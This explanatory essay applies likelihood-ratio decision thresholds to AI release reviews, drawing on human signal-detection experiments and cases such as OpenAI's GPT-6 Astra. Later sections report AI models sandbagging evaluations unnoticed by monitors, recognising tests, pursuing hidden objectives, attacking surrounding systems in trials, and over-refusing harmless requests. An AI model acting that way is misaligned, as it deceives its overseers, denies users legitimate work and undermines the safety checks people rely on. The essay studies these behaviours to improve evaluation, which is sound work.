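When the costs of the two errors were swapped, the students should have changed the likelihood-ratio threshold by a factor of 5.8, but on average they changed it by a factor of 1.6. When the share of faulty products changed, they should have moved the threshold by a factor of 32, but they moved it by a factor of about 7. On a logarithmic scale, the students made 0.26 of the optimal shift for the change in costs (α_v) and 0.55 of the optimal shift for the change in the share of faulty products (α_p).

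The display made a large difference. One group saw predictive values, which are the probability that a product is faulty after an alarm and the probability that it is intact without one. Another group saw the alarm's hit rate and correct-rejection rate, and a third saw neither. In a second experiment, with 57 students, Botzer and colleagues began with one situation and then changed either the fault rate or the costs, choosing changes that led to the same optimal threshold. The table converts the average settings to likelihood ratios.

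| Situation | Optimal threshold | Set by students shown predictive values | Set by students shown hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faulty, a false alarm 2.4 times as bad as a miss | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 85% faulty, same costs | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 30% faulty, a miss 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm | 0.42 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Students who saw predictive values, which change with the fault rate but not with the costs, overreacted to the fault rate and underreacted to the costs. Those who saw hit and correct-rejection rates responded about equally to the fault rate and the costs, but too little to both. The second group is another exception to the rule that payoffs have less effect than priors, which suggests that the difference depends partly on which measures people see.

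Many students said they had aimed for about 95 percent on one of the displayed probabilities and about 85 percent on the other. Botzer and colleagues wonder whether the 95 percent came from the 5 percent significance level taught in statistics courses, though no student mentioned this. People who aim for a target like this can take little account of the costs.

The group with predictive values still earned the best scores in both experiments, significantly better than those of the group with no extra information. Botzer and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Lehto and colleagues in which people moved an alarm threshold in the wrong direction about 30 percent of the time, yet performed nearly as well as people whose alarm was automatically set to the optimum. We would expect this from a flat reward curve, and it means that a high score is weak evidence that someone chose a good threshold.

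### When danger is rare and a miss is terrible

Suppose that the AI reviewer has the same two factors as the students in the first alarm experiment. In the earlier example with a 10 percent prior and a cost ratio of 1 to 20, β* was 0.45, so the default was to withhold. The reviewer's actual threshold is

exp(0.55 × ln 9 − 0.26 × ln 20) ≈ 1.5

This reviewer would release a system even with no evidence about it. Both factors are conservative, but the combined threshold is on the wrong side of 1, the neutral value, because the reviewer gives more weight to the rarity of danger than to the harm of a miss. If only 1 percent of systems are dangerous, the same factors give a threshold of 5.7, close to the optimal 4.95. The two errors nearly cancel in that case, but this is a coincidence that nobody should rely on.

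Searching for rare objects presents the same conflict. Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people looking for a tool among overlapping objects missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. A 2007 follow-up using simulated X-rays of luggage found that the main cause was a stricter cutoff rather than a loss of sensitivity.

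Rarity justifies a stricter cutoff, so the prevalence effect isn't always a mistake. It is a mistake when a baggage screener gives too little weight to the harm of a miss. Someone who sees thousands of harmless bags is constantly reminded that bombs are rare but seldom reminded how bad a miss would be. In the 2007 experiments, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback made people more willing to say yes when targets became rare again. An organization that tests AI systems could try something similar by mixing in systems it knows to be dangerous, but it would have to make sure that reviewers didn't overestimate how common dangerous systems are.

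### Costs that leak into confidence

One way to avoid these problems is to ask reviewers only how probable danger is and have someone else weigh how bad each kind of error would be, as Jeffrey proposed for scientists. This works only if the reviewers' probabilities aren't influenced by how bad the errors would be.

Locke and colleagues tested something close to this by asking people, after each judgment about the tilt, whether their confidence in it was high or low. Base rates should affect confidence because they change how likely the answer is to be right, but payoffs should not. Almost everyone either ignored both or let both affect their confidence. Only one person's confidence was best described by a model that used the base rates and left out the payoffs, and even that person adjusted too little.

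People who let payoffs influence their confidence judged an answer more likely to be true when it paid more. Locke and colleagues give the example of a pilot in fog who turns away from a possible mountain. Turning is sensible even if a collision is unlikely, but a pilot who judged as these people did would also become convinced that the mountain was there. Similarly, a reviewer who worries about catastrophic misses might report a 20 percent probability of danger when the evidence supports only 5 percent. A regulator who then applied a low cost ratio to that figure would count the concern about misses twice.

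The experiment did not reward people for accurate confidence, and some may have reported how much they expected to earn instead of how likely they were to be right. Paying people for accurate probabilities might reduce the effect of expected earnings on the confidence they report.

### From the laboratory to the review board

None of these experiments resembles a decision about releasing an AI system. Each participant in Locke and colleagues' study made 4,900 judgments, learned the result of every one and could win at most $20. A review board might make a dozen decisions a year. It may never learn whether a system it withheld was dangerous, and a serious miss could harm people who had no part in the decision. Board members can also spend weeks arguing about a single case.

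It would therefore be a mistake to apply an α of 0.5 from students to a regulator. The student results are a better guide to the direction of a regulator's error than to its size, and even the direction is uncertain when the priors and the costs conflict. Higher stakes might make people take the costs more seriously, but they might also make a board more afraid of being visibly wrong, which would move its cutoff closer to the one that maximises accuracy.

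Experience is unlikely to correct the error. The students in Busemeyer and Myung's experiment knew the costs and had 150 rounds of immediate feedback, yet many still ended up with cutoffs on the wrong side of neutral when they judged one case at a time. A board has far fewer cases and much less feedback.

But a board can calculate its cutoff, which participants in most of these experiments could not do. It can write down its prior and its cost ratio before the test results arrive, work out β*, and require a written reason for any departure from it. A display could also show the expected loss at each possible cutoff. Botzer and colleagues' students based their cutoffs on whichever probabilities were on the screen, and none of those displays combined the probabilities with the costs.

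## Is AI danger a binary state?

Even if a board works out β* in advance, the threshold rule assumes that a system is either dangerous or safe, that each state produces each test result with a fixed probability, that the board has two options, and that the costs of its errors are stable. All four are questionable for AI. OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful case for testing them.

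### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability in a risky field until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets two alternative criteria for Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

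On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. By September 1, when it published OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did. It released the model two days later with extra safeguards. In the terms of the threshold rule:

| Part of the decision | In Astra's case |
|---|---|
| State | Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, or it does not |
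| Evidence | Benchmark scores, and experts' attempts to use Astra against well-protected software |
| Acting | Adding the safeguards for a Critical model, and delaying or restricting release until they work |
| Miss | Treating a Critical model as merely High. The victims of the resulting cyberattacks bear most of the loss |
| False alarm | Imposing Critical safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. OpenAI pays for the delay and the monitoring, and users lose legitimate work that the safeguards interrupt |

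Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In other tests, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. A model without this ability would be very unlikely to produce a working attack by luck, so the likelihood ratio is very high. The remaining doubt is mostly about the word "many", since OpenAI's published examples involve browsers and one operating system.

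OpenAI had started to act on August 7, when it was much less sure. It gave no probability, but anyone who acts at a 10 percent probability treats a miss as at least nine times as bad as a false alarm.

The two errors also harm different people. Suppose a company bears the whole cost of a false alarm but only a quarter of the cost of a miss. If it counts only its own losses, its β* will be four times what it should be. This is an argument for having someone else set the cost ratio, even if the company runs the tests.

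### Danger comes in degrees

AI danger is a matter of degree. OpenAI's scale has more than two levels, and OpenAI rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The harm a model does also depends on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Whether Astra is dangerous therefore depends on which safeguards are in place and who is using it.

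The number of users may matter less than it seems. If twice as many people use a model in the same ways, its benefits and harms both roughly double, so the cost ratio stays the same. But opening the model to different people, such as anonymous users instead of known security teams, can change the ratio a lot.

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence that risky behavior is a matter of degree. Kumarage and colleagues gave 11 models 1,052 invented situations in which a model might deceive people, game a test or evade oversight. A grading model checked each answer, and the reasoning behind it, against a list of warning signs. An answer's score was the weighted share of these signs it contained, and the detection rate was the share of situations that scored above a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.5, detection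 rates fell smoothly for every model, from 48.2 to 2.9 percent for glm-5 and from 89.6 to 51.3 percent for its predecessor, glm-4.7. Kumarage and colleagues conclude that the scores have no natural break between safe and unsafe, so choosing a threshold involves a value judgment.

The study's smooth curves describe the scores, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the underlying state is binary, because overlapping scores from two distinct states can blend into a single smooth distribution. If half of a group of systems are dangerous and the scores in each half are normally distributed with equal spreads, the combined distribution has two peaks only when d′ is above 2. With a weaker test, the share of scores above a cutoff would fall smoothly as the cutoff rose, even if every system were definitely dangerous or definitely safe. Each curve also describes how one model's score varies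 across situations. Finding out whether models fall into two groups would require comparing many models.

Eleven models are too few to establish that detection rates fall into two groups. Kumarage and colleagues describe the models' rates at the default threshold of 0.3 as bimodal, with five below 36 percent and six above 46 percent. But the gap between 59 and 71 percent is slightly wider, so the rates could as easily be divided into three groups.

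Danger may not lie on a single scale. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying factor explained only 47 percent of the variation between models. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model could raise its average safety score by refusing indiscriminately. The researchers point out that any combined score includes a choice about how to value these outcomes.

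Kumarage and colleagues' results show why that choice matters. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2-Thinking have the same overall detection rate, 46.8 percent. In situations that tempt a model to corrupt safety research, the rates are 34 percent for GPT-OSS and 21 percent for Kimi. In situations that tempt it to manipulate future AI systems, they are 45 percent for GPT-OSS and 57 percent for Kimi. Which model is more dangerous depends on which behavior would do more harm.

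### A rule for graded danger

The decision rule is still simple if there are only two actions. Let θ stand for how dangerous the system is. It can take any number of values and describe several kinds of danger at once. For each value, let D(θ) be the loss from not acting minus the loss from acting, so that D(θ) is positive when acting is better and negative when it is worse.

After a result x, the expected loss of not acting minus the expected loss of acting is the average of D(θ), weighted by how probable each value of θ now is. The reviewer should act when this average is positive:

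Σ D(θ) × P(θ | x) > 0

(If θ is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.) Danger can have any number of dimensions, but they affect the decision only through D(θ), and the losses determine each dimension's weight.

Suppose that D(θ) takes only two values, M for every dangerous system and −F for every safe one. The condition becomes

M × P(dangerous | x) − F × P(safe | x) > 0

This is the condition from the first proof of the threshold rule, so it leads to LR(x) > β*. Danger can have many levels without affecting the rule, as long as the loss that acting prevents is the same at every dangerous level and the loss it causes is the same at every safe level.

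If D(θ) takes more than two values, call a system dangerous when D(θ) is positive and safe otherwise. Let M(x) be the average of D(θ) among dangerous systems that produce the result x, and let F(x) be the average of −D(θ) among safe ones that do. The rule is then

LR(x) > [P(safe) / P(dangerous)] × [F(x) / M(x)]

The rule looks almost the same, but the threshold now changes with the test result. A result can make danger more probable while also showing that any danger is probably mild. To calculate M(x), the reviewer needs to know how common each level of danger is within the dangerous class. The likelihood ratio also depends on these frequencies, because P(x | dangerous) is an average over the levels.

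Here is an example with three levels of danger and a test with three possible results:

| Level | Share of systems | D: loss avoided by acting | Clean result | Minor violations | Serious violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | −1 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Moderate | 8% | 5 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Severe | 2% | 80 | 1% | 4% | 95% |

A reviewer who applies the binary rule combines the moderate and severe levels. Then 10 percent of systems are dangerous, and the average net cost of a miss is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 20. With F equal to 1, β* is 9/20, or 0.45, as in the earlier examples. The two rules give these answers:

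| Result | Likelihood ratio | Binary rule | Average of D after the result | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.27 | Release | −0.80 | Release |
| Minor violations | 1.17 | Withhold | −0.14 | Release |
| Serious violations | 8.6 | Withhold | 18.1 | Withhold |

The two rules disagree about minor violations. This result raises the probability of danger from 10 to 11.5 percent, well above the p* of 4.8 percent, so under the binary rule the reviewer withholds the system. But it lowers the probability of severe danger from 2 to 0.2 percent, because severely dangerous systems nearly always commit serious violations. The average net cost of a miss therefore falls from 20 to 6.5, which raises the likelihood-ratio threshold to 1.39, above this result's ratio of 1.17. The reviewer should now release a system that they should have withheld without a test, even though the result makes danger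 slightly more probable. Following the binary rule instead raises the expected loss per system from 0.405 to 0.456, or by 13 percent.

The mix of levels can determine whether a result counts as evidence for or against danger. If moderate and severe systems each made up 5 percent of the total, the likelihood ratio for minor violations would be 0.77 instead of 1.17. Two reviewers who agree on the test's error rates at every level and on a 10 percent prior for danger could therefore still disagree about whether minor violations make danger more or less probable.

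One remedy is to move the line, so that the reviewer asks only whether the system is *severe* and combines the other two levels. The prior odds against severity are 49 to 1, and acting on a system that isn't severe adds 0.51 to the loss on average, so β* is 49 × 0.51/80, or 0.31. The likelihood ratios for the three results are 0.02, 0.11 and 13.5, and the binary rule now gives the right answer for all three. It works because the values of D below the line, −1 and 5, are close together compared with 80. A binary question is a good approximation when most of the difference in loss is between the two classes rather than within them, which favors narrow questions about severe harms.

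### When the system can recognize the test

An AI system might change its behavior because it knows what result would lead the reviewer to withhold it, whereas the amount of smoke in a room does not depend on how sensitive the smoke alarm is. Deliberately underperforming on a test is usually called sandbagging.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) models such a system mathematically. The system faces 50 test tasks and on each one chooses among five actions, some of which tend to produce more dangerous responses than others. Each response gets a danger score. If the running total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut the system down or retrain it. Otherwise, they release it, and it can do whatever it likes for some further period. The system knows the limit and values dangerous responses in proportion to their scores.

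The best strategy for such a system is to hold back during the test. With a lenient limit, it takes its most dangerous action for the first five to ten tasks and then switches to a mixture of milder ones. With a strict limit, it switches to the safest action sooner and stays with it more consistently. The longer it expects to operate freely after release, the more it holds back during the test.

Dyer and colleagues then tried to distinguish this system from a merely incompetent one that always takes the safest action. They calculated how probable each sequence of scores was under the two explanations and compared the ratio with a threshold, following Neyman and Pearson. In simulations, this worked almost perfectly when the limit was lenient. With a limit one fifth as high, it was almost useless, even when the system expected only 100 steps of freedom, twice the length of the test. A strict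 limit forces the sandbagging system to act so much like the incompetent one that their scores look the same, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

Making a safety test stricter can make its results less informative. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping systems from knowing how strict the limit is or how much freedom they would have after release. But their results come from simulations of an idealized agent, and the test relies on knowing exactly how safe and dangerous systems would behave. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated system might anticipate their test too.

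The proofs of the threshold rule assume that P(x | dangerous) is fixed, but it can change with the policy if dangerous systems adapt, as attackers do to airport screening. Acting when the likelihood ratio exceeds β* is still right for a single result, if the reviewer accounts for sandbagging when calculating the ratio. However, a policy that is best against the systems' present behavior may no longer be best once they adapt to it.

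The effect on the likelihood ratio is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a share s of dangerous systems recognize the test and produce exactly the results that a safe system would, while the others behave as before. Then

new LR(x) = s + (1 − s) × old LR(x)

If a share s of dangerous systems can imitate safe ones, no test result can have a likelihood ratio below s. When s is 0.5, a reviewer with a β* of 0.45 should therefore withhold every system, however well it does on the test. With a β* of 4.95 and a d′ of 2 for the systems that don't imitate, the same share of imitators raises the best cutoff from 1.80 to 2.09 and lowers the hit rate from 58 to 24 percent.

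Nobody knows how large s is for real systems, but there are reasons not to assume it is zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when researchers push it to, Astra can underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. This is evidence of ability, and the same document reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol did. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of trials and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may recognize such traps. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

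Kumarage and colleagues have the same difficulty explaining why detection rates fell from 71 percent for glm-4.7 to 14 percent for glm-5. They say that glm-5 could be better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend, or better at recognizing tests, and that they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

Some kinds of sandbagging can be detected from a model's answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extremely cautious on part or all of a benchmark, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, this method caught at least 90 percent of models that held back selectively but only 35 percent of those that held back on every question. Adding a comparison with each model's past results raised the figures to between 94 and 97 percent. However, these models were following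 an instruction, and a model that had learned to avoid detection might be much harder to catch.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is mainly a problem for results that suggest a system is safe. A system can hide an ability to break into computers, but it cannot fake a working attack. OpenAI's finding that Astra met the Critical threshold therefore does not depend on whether Astra was trying its best, though a finding that it fell short would have.

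### More than two actions

OpenAI had many options besides releasing or withholding Astra. It paused some training for two weeks, isolated its research computers more strictly and added monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. At release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

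The threshold rule extends easily to more than two actions. The reviewer calculates the expected loss of each action and chooses the action with the lowest. If there are still only two states, the likelihood ratio contains everything the reviewer needs from the evidence, and each additional action adds at most one threshold.

For example, suppose the reviewer can also release a system with restrictions:

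| Action | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 20 |
| Restrict | 0.2 | 6 |
| Withhold | 1 | 0 |

Restricting a system instead of releasing it adds 0.2 to the loss if the system is safe and reduces it by 14 if the system is dangerous. With a 1 percent prior probability of danger, the threshold between releasing and restricting is 99 × 0.2/14, or 1.4. Withholding instead of restricting adds 0.8 if the system is safe and reduces the loss by 6 if it is dangerous, so the threshold there is 99 × 0.8/6, or 13.2. The reviewer should release systems with a likelihood ratio below 1.4, restrict those between 1.4 and 13.2, and withhold those above 13.2.

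In the earlier example with three possible results, the best policy was to withhold only the alarming systems, which gave an expected loss of 0.150. When restriction is also an option, the reviewer should restrict both the ambiguous systems (likelihood ratio 2) and the alarming ones (likelihood ratio 10), which lowers the expected loss to 0.128. A reviewer who considers only release or a ban may therefore be too lenient with some systems and too strict with others.

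Further testing is another option, but it needs a different calculation because its value depends on what the reviewer might learn.

When an unnecessary action would do little harm, the reviewer may not need to determine the state. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for the ability to do AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the most pressing risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The likelihood-ratio rule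 supports this approach because an unnecessary report does little harm compared with overlooking a real danger. This makes p* low, and if a developer can't confidently rule out the capability, the probability that the model has it is probably above p*.

### Decisions made once

Neyman and Pearson defended their tests by how rarely the tests would lead to mistakes in the long run. But a company releases a model like Astra only once, and Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. It may seem strange to justify a release decision by an average over many cases that will never happen.

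The threshold rule does not depend on those cases, because its first proof concerns a single result. Someone who accepts that a 5 percent chance of a large loss can outweigh a 95 percent chance of a small gain can apply the rule to a one-time decision.

The main difficulty is getting the numbers. Nobody can count how many models like Astra have turned out to be Critical, the way doctors can count patients with a disease, so the prior and much of the likelihood ratio are judgments.

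The harm from a wrong decision can also change while the reviewer is deciding. Between August 7 and September 3, OpenAI became more confident that Astra was Critical, but went from pausing work on it to releasing it. These changes are consistent if the new safeguards reduced the harm that release would do. Suppose the probability that Astra is Critical was 95 percent. Release would then be better than withholding only if the net harm of releasing a Critical model, with its safeguards, is less than one nineteenth of the net harm of withholding a model that isn't Critical. If the reviewer is certain that the model is Critical, release makes sense only if its benefits are at least as large as its remaining harms. OpenAI said it released Astra because the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That is a judgment about how much harm release would do, which the test results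 that established Astra's capabilities do not settle.

Other companies' decisions affect M too. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers will probably use that one, and withholding Astra will prevent less harm. If software makers spend the delay fixing the flaws Astra found, a later release will do less harm.

Once a model is in use, its developer makes many smaller decisions that fit the rule much better. OpenAI monitors Astra's actions and reviews the suspicious ones. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert in OpenAI's own research, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default is therefore to pause, which is right if β* for the alerts that reach staff is below 1. There are many such alerts, a pause is easy to reverse, and staff can often find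 out afterward whether the activity was harmful, so they can count their errors and adjust the threshold, as a hospital can.

### Capabilities and overall danger

The rule fits best when the question is whether a system has a particular dangerous capability. For example, the answer to "Can this model break into well-protected software without human help?" depends little on who is asking. Testers can look for the capability directly, success is hard to fake, and a positive answer implies particular safeguards. Differences in capability among the models that can do this, and among those that can't, may still matter, but less than if the question covered every kind of danger.

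Even a named capability needs a precise definition. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which might happen much earlier. A model could have met only one of these definitions, so two evaluators using different definitions could have disagreed about whether it had crossed the threshold, even with identical evidence. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

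The question "Is this system dangerous?" fits the likelihood-ratio threshold rule badly. Systems can be dangerous in many unrelated ways, so there is no single probability of a test result given a dangerous system until someone decides how common each kind of danger is. The losses range from minor to catastrophic. The answer also depends on the safeguards and the users, and a yes does not determine which of many possible responses is best. A reviewer can still use the general rule for graded danger, but needs a probability and a loss for each possibility.

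A reviewer can split the question of whether a system is dangerous into a list of named capabilities and apply the threshold rule to each. This works well when each capability has its own remedy, such as a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons. When the remedy is to withhold the whole system, the reviewer has to add up the expected losses before deciding, because judging each capability separately can lead to a bad decision. Suppose there are ten separate dangers, each with a probability of 2 percent, and that missing any one of them loses 20 units while withholding a safe system loses 1. Each danger is below the p* of 4.8 percent, so a reviewer who took them one at a time would release the system. But the expected loss from releasing it is 10 × 0.02 × 20, or 4 units, and the expected loss from withholding it is at most 1.

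## Estimating likelihood ratios without confirmed dangerous systems

Answering even a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into well-protected software, requires estimating how often a dangerous system would produce the test result and how often a safe one would. Most AI dangers, unlike most diseases, have few or no confirmed cases, so the reviewer has to use a substitute and judge how closely it resembles a dangerous system.

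### Why both rates are hard to count

Astra is the only Critical model, and one example is too few to estimate how often a test would catch the next one. Confirmed examples are even scarcer for misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, because a misaligned system might hide this. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

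The confirmed cases are also a biased sample. If developers learn that a system is dangerous only when it fails their tests, the tests will have caught every confirmed case, so the measured hit rate will be 100 percent no matter how many dangerous systems passed.

The denominator requires systems known to be safe, but a system that has passed every test may be a dangerous one that the tests missed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their sandbagging detector to flag 10 percent of 171 ordinary models, and so counted all 171 as honest.

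Mistakes of this kind distort the likelihood ratio of a flag more than that of a clean result. If 5 percent of the supposedly safe reference group is in fact dangerous, the earlier test, which flags 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones, will have a measured false-alarm rate of 13.5 percent. The likelihood ratio of a flag will then appear to be 5.9 instead of 8, while that of a clean result rises only from 0.22 to 0.23. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of b/(1 − a), where b is the miss rate and a is the false-alarm rate. Since 1 − a is usually close to 1, the strength of a reassuring result depends mostly on b, which can't be measured without dangerous systems.

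### What a clean run is worth

Kaur starts with the simplest kind of reassuring evidence, a series of trials with no harmful answers. Let q1 be the probability that one trial produces a harmful answer if the system is dangerous, and q0 the same probability if it is safe. If the trials are independent, a dangerous system gets through n of them cleanly with probability (1 − q1)ⁿ and a safe one with probability (1 − q0)ⁿ, so

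LR(clean run) = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]ⁿ

Over 520 prompts, a dangerous system with a harm rate of 0.001 produces a clean run 59.4 percent of the time, and a safe one with a harm rate of 0.0005 does so 77.1 percent of the time. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the likelihood ratio of 0.77 mentioned earlier.

Kaur's release rule is the threshold rule seen from the developer's side. Let L be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and O the prior odds on danger. The rule is to release the system if

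LR ≤ 1 / (L × O)

Here 1/L is the cost ratio and 1/O is the prior odds against danger, so the right-hand side is β*.

Setting the likelihood ratio of a clean run equal to β* and solving for n gives the number of clean trials the developer needs:

n = ln β* / ln[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]

If the prior odds are even and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β* is 0.01. The table compares this with the β* of 0.45 from the reviewer's example, assuming that safe systems give half as many harmful answers as dangerous ones.

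| Harmful answers from a dangerous system | Clean prompts needed if β* = 0.45 | Clean prompts needed if β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 159 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,596 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15,969 | 92,097 |

If the harm is ten times rarer, the test must be ten times longer. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the feasible limit, and the last figure is just within it. Testing for a harm that appears once in 100,000 answers would take about 921,000 clean prompts, and Kaur concludes that developers should look for another kind of evidence in that case instead of building a bigger benchmark.

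These harm rates are assumptions about what "dangerous" and "safe" mean, and the number of prompts needed is sensitive to them. If a safe system never gives a harmful answer, the number falls from 915 to 459. If it gives 90 percent as many harmful answers as a dangerous one, the number rises to about 4,600.

A harmful answer isn't always evidence of danger either. Suppose a dangerous system gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time and a safe one 0.5 percent of the time. Over 520 prompts, the dangerous system should give about five harmful answers and the safe one between two and three. A run with exactly one therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.15, which favors safety. If both rates were ten times lower, the same result would have a ratio of 1.54, which slightly favors danger. These calculations apply to how often a system does harm. Kaur notes that one reproduced success is strong evidence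 that a system can do something at all, as Astra's working attacks were.

### Why a successful attack may prove nothing

Companies often test a model by hiring a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses, and then report how often the attacks succeeded. That figure estimates one rate, but the likelihood ratio depends on two, the success rate against dangerous systems (q1) and the success rate against safe ones (q0). A successful attack has a likelihood ratio of q1/q0, and a failed one has a ratio of (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). If the two rates are equal, both ratios are 1, however high the rates are.

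Suppose an attack procedure succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones. A single failed attack then has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that matching this with a fixed list of prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers if dangerous systems respond harmfully at a rate of 0.001 and safe ones at 0.0005. If the procedure still succeeded against 90 percent of dangerous systems but also 85 percent of safe ones, five failed attacks would have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence of safety than the single failure. A developer who wants to show that a system is safe should therefore look for attacks that work much better on dangerous systems than on safe ones, because adding prompts that barely separate the two is slow.

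Scoring can also change the two rates. A grader who counts borderline answers as harmful may raise the harm rate enough to make a short test useful, but only if dangerous systems give more borderline answers than safe ones do.

### When trials are not independent

The formula for a clean run multiplies the same ratio n times, which is right only if each trial gives new information. Benchmark writers often write prompts by rewording a smaller number of templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

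A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. For families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153. If the harm rate is 1 percent for a dangerous system and half a percent for a safe one, the correction raises the likelihood ratio of a clean run from 0.07 to 0.46. A reviewer with a β* of 0.45 would release the system at 0.07 but should withhold it at 0.46. Kaur calls this use of the correction approximate and recommends modeling the correlation directly when it matters.

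Red teams can overcount even more severely. If an expert tries 100 attacks, choosing each one based on the last, the whole series is one trial, which Kaur calls a campaign. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or a new random seed. Counting each attack as a trial would multiply the apparent evidence by 100.

Published results often omit the information needed to make these corrections. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Kaur looked at nine such documents from AI companies and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the documents described how correlated the answers were.

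### Building a dangerous system on purpose

The most direct substitute for a confirmed dangerous system is one that researchers have made dangerous. Engineers call a system known to have the property being tested for a positive control, and they use it to measure how often a test detects that property. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

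Blind audits come closest to the reviewer's situation, because the auditors do not know what the flaw is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, did not. All four teams examined the same model, so the exercise shows little about how well audits detect other flaws. It included no model without a hidden objective, so it cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

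*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team could not reliably tell which ones did. Further training brought out the full ability of the models that were holding back, but it sometimes improved innocent ones too, causing false alarms that a test without innocent models would have missed.

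Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide the clearest numbers, from models that they instructed to hold back. The measured hit rate depended heavily on the instruction. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 10 percent, their blind test gives these results:

| How the model held back | Share caught | Likelihood ratio if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% | 0.03 |
| Only on its weakest category of harm | 90% | 0.11 |
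| On every question, after being offered an incentive | 70% | 0.33 |
| On every question, after a plain instruction or in a persona | 18–20% | about 0.9 |

A reviewer with a β* of 0.45 should release an unflagged system if the danger resembles any of the first three rows, and withhold it if the danger resembles the last. Comparison with past results caught most of the remaining cases, but someone testing a new model has no past results to compare against.

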